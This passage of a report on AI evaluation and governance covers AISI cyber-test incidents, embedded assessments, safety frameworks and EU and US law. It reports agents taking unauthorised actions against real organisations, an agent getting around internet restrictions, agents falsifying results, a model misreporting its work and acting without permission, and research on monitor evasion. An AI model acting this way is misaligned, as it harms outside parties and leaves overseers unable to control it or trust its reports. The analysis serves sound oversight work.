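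AISI had an incident of its own during a test in July 2026. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that agents working on a single hacking challenge had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

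It is better to calculate rates per run than per action, because one run can include several linked actions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%, with an interval from near zero to 15%. These rates are for one challenge under unusual conditions. OpenAI explains that AISI had switched off Sol's cyber filters and given the agents live internet access. The instructions listed the permitted networks but did not specify how agents could use the internet, and AISI identified this omission as a possible cause of the out-of-bounds actions.

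Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's conclusion that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and the institute's caveat that it did not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

Anthropic approached the same problem by searching its records. After its four incidents, it scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in the records searched. Four divided by 9.2 million does not measure the risk, however, because many of those runs probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. The search may also have missed cases. If it detected only half of all serious incidents, it would still have found all four known ones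 about 6% of the time, and more often if the four resembled each other. They probably did, because the same partner built the evaluations in which they occurred.

METR wants developers to log incidents systematically, even when the law doesn't require them to report incidents. It also wants the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Systematic logs would make it harder to dismiss an incident as a one-off. To calculate how often incidents occur, developers would also need to record how many runs gave the models a similar opportunity.

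### Embedded assessments

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished product could not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outside evaluator who sees only the model cannot check those controls.

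An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators about the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work would have. The evaluators usually work in the company's offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock and colleagues count the OpenAI investigation as the second embedded assessment of an AI developer. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic committed to hosting more embedded assessments.

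Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments start with three questions: whether monitors catch harmful activity by internal agents, whether those agents can bypass the restrictions on them, and whether models show signs of deception or similar behaviour at any stage of development. They want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get any information they requested unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

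Companies have reason to hesitate, because on-site evaluators may see trade secrets or find misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits, and assessments take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Because a company could also use this right to hide embarrassing findings, they suggest that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

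Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. Evaluators could have desks, passes and logins and still learn nothing that supports a claim about safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Suppose a company claims that its monitor flags at least 95% of harmful actions by its agents. Reading the policy and interviewing staff would show an evaluator only that a monitor exists. To test the claim, the evaluator could stage 100 harmful actions. If the monitor flagged 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%, which is evidence against the claim.

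Evaluators' independence matters as much as their methods. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that developers should not own or govern the organisations that assess them, do other significant business with them or make rewards depend on the findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. A reader who compares AISI's and OpenAI's rankings of Astra and Sol, for instance, can see that which model ranks higher depends on the test.

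## Advising executives on whether to release a model

An executive deciding whether to release a model may weigh benchmark scores, trials with people, simulated attacks and tests of behaviour. Many developers have published safety frameworks that set out in advance how they will use such results to decide. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples. Some developers now also use these documents to meet legal duties.

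### From a threshold to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes two stages that frameworks typically share. In the first, the developer's own staff test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer moves to the second stage, which involves adding safeguards, testing how well they work and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum notes that this judgment depends partly on where people will use the model and on the wider risk landscape, so the same test results could justify release in one setting and delay in another.

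The developer of Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, would go through both stages. Its threshold is "substantial help to unskilled attackers", which nobody can measure directly. Suppose the company decides that copying the records from 70% of the simulated dental practices would count as reaching it. The company also sets a lower line at 50%, above which it must either add safeguards or find better evidence that Tern is below the threshold. The margin allows for criminals who get more out of Tern than the evaluators did, and for improvements before the next test. Tern succeeds against 60% of the practices, which is above the lower line, so the company adds filters. Hostile testers then succeed against only 2%, and the executive still has to decide whether that is low enough.

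OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model at the "High" level is deployed. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) notes that OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgement" of all the evidence. A score above a cutoff therefore does not by itself determine whether the model has reached the threshold.

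### When a company cannot rule out a threshold

Developers often treat a threshold as reached when they "cannot rule out" that it has been. The confidence interval for Tern's success rate, about 45% to 74%, includes the 70% threshold, so the company cannot rule out that Tern has reached it. Under this rule, the company would add the safeguards.

The rule makes sense when a missed danger costs much more than an unnecessary precaution. Suppose needless safeguards would cost the company £1 million, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause £99 million of harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the safeguards would prevent all the harm, they are worth adding when

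*p* × 99 > (1 − *p*) × 1

which is true whenever *p* is above 1%. An executive should still ask for an estimate of *p*, because "cannot rule out" is equally true at 2% and at 60%. A 2% chance may justify a week of further tests, and a 60% chance may justify rebuilding the launch plan.

Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 followed this rule. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Planning this way avoids arguments over borderline scores and gives staff time to prepare. But if a company treats every new model as high risk, the threshold no longer helps an executive distinguish between models, and the release decision depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

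Companies use a more lenient standard to judge safeguards than to judge a model's capabilities. Nobody can rule out that a filter will fail, so OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A developer can therefore be very cautious about what its model can do while being fairly optimistic about its own ability to control the model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. Its framework gives two ways for a model to reach the level:

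- The model finds previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) and develops working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- The model plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Because Critical safeguards apply during development, OpenAI had to act before it had better evidence. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all of Astra's agentic work, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also test Astra more before any release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

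OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. In case Astra had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

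This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the "many" and "without human intervention" parts of the threshold, because OpenAI described only a few targets and experts led the most demanding assessments. No single test measured what the threshold describes, and OpenAI reached its conclusion from all the evidence together. That was a reasonable judgement given the consequences of being wrong, and AISI's Zero Energy result later supported it.

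The September post's opening also paraphrases the threshold loosely. OpenAI writes there that Astra can attack many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional human help could fit that description and still fall short of "without human intervention". OpenAI gives the exact wording further down, and an executive's briefing should use it.

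OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. For the other 8.5% of requests to Astra, OpenAI relies on further layers, including classifiers, monitoring of risky accounts and restricted access to Astra's most advanced abilities. If a second layer stopped 95% of these, about 0.4% of all requests would succeed. The true figure could be higher, because a trick that works on the model may also work on the classifier. OpenAI did not state how much remaining risk would have been too much.

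OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An adviser should give the executive an estimate of these false alarms along with the refusal rate, because the company may later loosen the filters if customers complain.

### Anthropic's judgements about weapons

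OpenAI had to decide whether Astra had reached the company's highest level, while Anthropic's hardest recent decisions have been about whether its models remain below a threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse, according to Anthropic's transparency pages.

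Tests are becoming less useful for showing that a model is still below a threshold. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test cannot show how far the model is from the next threshold. According to the summary in *Section 2*, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of many concrete evaluations, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls. Evaluators can write harder tests or ask experts what the model still does badly, but the experts may disagree about how much those weaknesses would hinder an attacker.

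Anthropic also assesses new models by comparing them with earlier ones. It had rated Claude Fable 5 as posing a very low risk of harm through misaligned behaviour. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic gave it the same rating. This saves work, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to later models. In September, Anthropic rated the risk for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low" rather than "very low", because it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A company that approved Opus 5 in July because of its "very low" rating would have good reason to review that decision.

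The wording of a threshold can change as models approach it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the threshold under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. In its 28 May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

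The new wording is more specific, but it also seems harder to satisfy, because a model could greatly help an expert team without replacing a world-leading specialist. The change could matter in unclear cases such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged in June to be below CB-2, though that does not show that Anthropic changed the wording to get this result. When a threshold is reworded, an adviser can judge the same evidence against both versions. If the results differ, the adviser should tell the executive that the difference comes from the wording.

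### How a safety case works

Developers can set out such judgements in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer states a top claim, divides it into sub-claims and gives evidence for each one.

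Suppose Tern's developer wants to offer the model to the public with its filters on. The top claim is that this will lead to very few extra thefts of patient records. The table lists three sub-claims, all of which must be true, and how confident the company's reviewers are in each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop at least 99% of hacking requests. | Testers made 300 attempts and never got past them. | 95% |
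| The company catches at least three-quarters of users who keep trying. | Staff posed as persistent attackers 50 times, and the company caught 45. | 90% |
| Nobody can obtain a copy of Tern without the filters. | The security team has written a description of its controls. | 70% |

If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 60%. Even if they are related, it cannot exceed 70%, the confidence in the weakest. More testing of the filters might raise confidence in the first sub-claim to 99%, but the combined probability would only reach about 62%. If outside specialists tried to steal a copy of the model and failed, and confidence in the third sub-claim rose to 95%, the combined probability would be about 81%. The executive should therefore pay for the attempted theft first.

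The argument also makes an unstated assumption about how many thieves use Tern and how often they try before the company catches them. The number of thefts depends on both, even if all three sub-claims are true. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that reviewers look for such assumptions. It also warns against treating an absence of evidence as proof of safety, ignoring unfavourable results, arguing in a circle and underestimating attackers. The company's third sub-claim is also vulnerable because, as the Forum points out, controls may not work the way documents describe.

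Outsiders are starting to test claims of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess it from the inside. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors cannot detect that reasoning, finding no attempts in internal use is much less reassuring.

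### OpenAI's proposal for training

Developers can also write safety cases for training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

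Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would track whether models recognise tests, set levels at which that recognition blocks a training run, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

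The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, because the reviewers OpenAI named all come from management. He also wanted developers to record a misalignment incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it, because otherwise a good sandbox could hide a model's repeated attempts to escape.

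The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so they do not settle whether a finished model is fit for customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release. An executive who receives a release proposal under this system can ask what reviewers objected to at the earlier stages.

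### Mixed results under one label

An executive with little time may see only a risk level. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "Medium". Samadi traces this rating to separate results for text and voice, which OpenAI had compared with material from people using thresholds it had registered in advance. Voice came out as low risk, and text "marginally" crossed from low into medium.

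Using the higher of the two ratings was cautious, and the card explained the difference. But Samadi argues that readers are more likely to remember the category than its qualifications. Somebody planning a voice product would have concluded from "Medium" that the risk was higher than OpenAI's voice tests found. A slightly longer summary, such as "Low for voice, just above the Medium threshold for text", avoids this mistake.

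OpenAI has since dropped this label. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the levels to High and Critical and removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Two levels are easier to connect to required actions, but they put models that barely reach High in the same category as models just short of Critical, so the results behind the label matter even more.

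### Why developers want flexible rules

Developers argue that they cannot write all the tests in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that existing tests had missed but that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited use. The model would have passed if OpenAI's framework had required only the original tests. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

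Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Samadi, the company acknowledged that it could not specify in advance exactly which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Instead, the new policy requires the company to make a strong argument for safety, and puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on regular reports about overall risk.

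This approach lets a company use new evidence, but it also makes it easier for the company to choose its standard of proof after seeing the results. The company can reduce that risk by writing down, before each round of tests, which results would delay the release. If it then changes its mind, it has to explain why, and the board can compare the explanation with the original plan.

Commercial pressure makes such a record more important. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the February rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival and leave the world no safer. But every competitor can reason the same way, and if they all do, none will stop.

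OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of its agents got around internet restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds that each company would cross only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

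Shared thresholds would make caution less of a disadvantage if companies could agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Until companies have a measure that rivals can check, each will have to trust the others' reports or accept the disadvantage of being the first to hold back.

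### A release that tests stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

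These findings were about behaviour, whereas the framework's High and Critical levels describe capabilities. OpenAI compared the new model with the one it would replace, which is easier than deciding how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. But a new model can match its predecessor and still behave badly. GPT-6 Astra had itself attacked software outside its permitted scope in AISI's simulation.

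The case shows that test results can stop a release at a late stage, but this decision was easier than some. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell, and it hoped to train better versions from the same base model. But Anthropic had just released the stronger Opus 5.5, so waiting still put OpenAI at some disadvantage. The decision would have been harder if GPT-6.1 Astra had been honest and popular with testers, and the only objection had been a 5% chance that it would help attackers.

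## Laws that turn test results into duties

The European Union and several American states now require developers to test their most powerful models and report on the results. Developers cannot rewrite these laws as they can their own safety frameworks. Few of the laws set a score that triggers a legal consequence, but a test result can still have legal effect because it may bring a model under a law, contradict a developer's published statements or justify an official investigation.

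### How the EU classifies models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials judge with technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

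The Commission bases these designations on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it.

A provider can contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A low score helps the provider here, so it has little reason to elicit the model's full ability. An official who receives the score should ask how hard the provider tried to raise it.

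The provider also needs to compare its model with others. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives the Act's explanation that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, can copy records from 60% of simulated dental practices, while the leading models can do so from 95%. Its provider could argue that Tern lacks high-impact capabilities, even though it might still be able to steal a real practice's records.

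### Why computing power stands in for capability

Developers can calculate computing power before training starts, whereas they can only measure a model's capabilities once they have a model to test. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The developer therefore knows in advance that the duties will probably apply. The estimate also does not depend on how well anybody wrote the prompts for a test.

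More computing power has generally produced more capable models, but the relationship changes as methods improve. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one trained with only 5 × 10²⁴, which would fall below the threshold. A count of training operations also omits gains made after training, when better software or more time to work on each problem can make the same model much more capable.

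California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that this left out DeepSeek's latest models, although American government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those results cannot bring a model under the Californian law if its computing power was below the threshold. In the EU they could contribute to a designation, but weak safeguards alone would not show that a model has high-impact capabilities.

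An expert report commissioned after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, recommended that thresholds take account of risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" as well as its size (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). The law that followed kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test for its heavier duties. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates each year, which the legislature can adopt or ignore. The European Commission can amend its threshold more directly, through delegated acts.

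### What a European model report must contain

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures, but the article sets no pass mark. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to comply. Providers may sign the code or show compliance by other means.

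CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as giving signatories a "presumption of conformity". Under the code's terms, however, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A lawyer should therefore tell a signatory that following the code greatly strengthens its position but does not prove that it complies.

Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. The 70% success rate that Tern's developer chose would qualify, but "substantial help to unskilled attackers" alone would not. The developer must also add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail.

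A signatory's framework has to include at least one tier above the model's current level. If the highest tier is "Critical" and a model reaches it, as GPT-6 Astra did for hacking, the signatory has to define a higher tier. Otherwise it would have no threshold for deciding when the next increase in ability requires a new decision.

Before release, the signatory normally sends the Commission's AI Office a model report that justifies its decision to proceed. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks. It must also describe how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the model's scores compare with human scores. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

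When Reed and colleagues graded developers' published reports, they found neither such conditions nor sample questions. The code requires developers to give officials both, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Five sample tasks may be too few to reveal a faulty test. If 16% of the tasks have faulty marking, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested, five random tasks have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.84⁵) of including at least one of them, and twenty have about a 97% chance. An official would still have to recognise the fault, which may require running the marking software on a correct answer.

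The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from it. A customer or local official may therefore have to rely on a short summary of evidence that the AI Office holds in full.

The code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Its glossary accepts best practice, defined as what model providers accept among themselves, as one way to meet that standard. If every provider gave evaluators three days of access, a provider could argue that three days was appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the word more precise. The lowest lets evaluators query the model and read its outputs, while the highest lets them inspect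 and retrain it and gives them comprehensive information. The paper suggests the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a step change in capabilities or for cases where a release decision depends on the results.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

An outside finding can start an official investigation. Under Article 90, an independent scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons, but need not prove that the risk exists. A published evaluation could supply much of this material.

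The AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so without an alert, for example when the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether it complied with the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the model's weights, its source code and all the access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can make the provider turn off logging that would reveal how officials use the model, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and train its next model on them.

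The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, staff and resources. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert. This helps because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. An alarming test result might establish the risk, but officials would also have to identify a breach, such as a failure to assess or reduce that risk. If the Commission later proposes a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide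 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework that explains how it assesses whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk" and how the results affect its safeguards and release decisions. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

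According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks, so a developer could apparently comply by honestly describing a weak test.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Tern's developer published that it tests every model "with the best available elicitation", but its staff spent one afternoon on default prompts, the reported 60% could be accurate while the statement about the method was false. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty (California Governor's Office, 2025), and internal test records would show what the company knew.

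Holding companies to promises they write themselves can reward vagueness. A company that promises "at least 300 attempts to bypass the filters" breaks its promise if it stops at 200, but it is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate testing". The law would produce better evidence if officials also specified how much detail a company's framework must contain.

Some test results also determine whether an event counts as a reportable "critical safety incident". The statute covers incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It has one other category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI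 safety plans* (2026) leaves out this category and describes the law as covering only the others.

The exception lets evaluators test for deception without every deception they elicit counting as an incident. It is harder to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they falsified results during an evaluation designed to test hacking rather than deception. Their developer could also argue that the deception was easy to notice and did not show a higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer would have to resolve both points before deciding whether the category applied.

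### Problems of implementation

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report identifies three early choices that will shape the results: which companies the rules cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports.

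Identifying the important reports can be harder than collecting them. An office that receives one report of a model bypassing its monitor and 200 reports of harmless malfunctions needs technical staff to recognise the important one. A narrow definition of a reportable incident reduces the number of reports but may exclude early warnings. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger evaluation sector and enough information on serious incidents. Their group had close ties to people who will implement the law or be subject to it. One writer has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

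Other states are adding their own requirements. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and model reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and help officials review the frameworks.

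Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, and its independent compliance audits begin in 2028. A compliance audit can establish that a developer ran the tests its framework promised, but may not show that the tests were good unless the auditor also examines whether they support the developer's conclusions.

In 2026 California passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December.

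On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design successor models. The experts who advised on the recommendations want critical incidents reported within 48 hours. These are proposals, so an adviser should not present them as existing duties.

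The experts also suggest that state officials consider assigning evaluators to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. State assignment would reduce that pressure, but officials would need to be able to match an evaluator's skills to the model, since an independent expert in biology may be little help in a test of hacking.

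### Federal proposals and the billion-dollar trigger

The United States still has no general federal law on frontier AI. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, the government cannot use it to make a company act on a bad test result.

Members of Congress are considering several bills. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act in the House would allow the government to halt dangerous deployments, and John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill in the Senate, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by registered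 outside evaluators.

The power to stop a model would be much narrower than these duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a model could be stopped only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

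Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that officials could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. That is true of the power to block the model, but the duties to test and report would still apply. A stronger objection is to the trigger itself, because a model that seemed likely to cause $900 million of damage would fall below it. The trigger also specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so it is unclear how likely a $2 billion loss would have to be before a judge could act.

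A high trigger also protects companies from officials who might halt a product on weak evidence. Anthropic has an interest in that protection because export controls interrupted access to two of its models for more than two weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

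### The four-fifths rule in hiring

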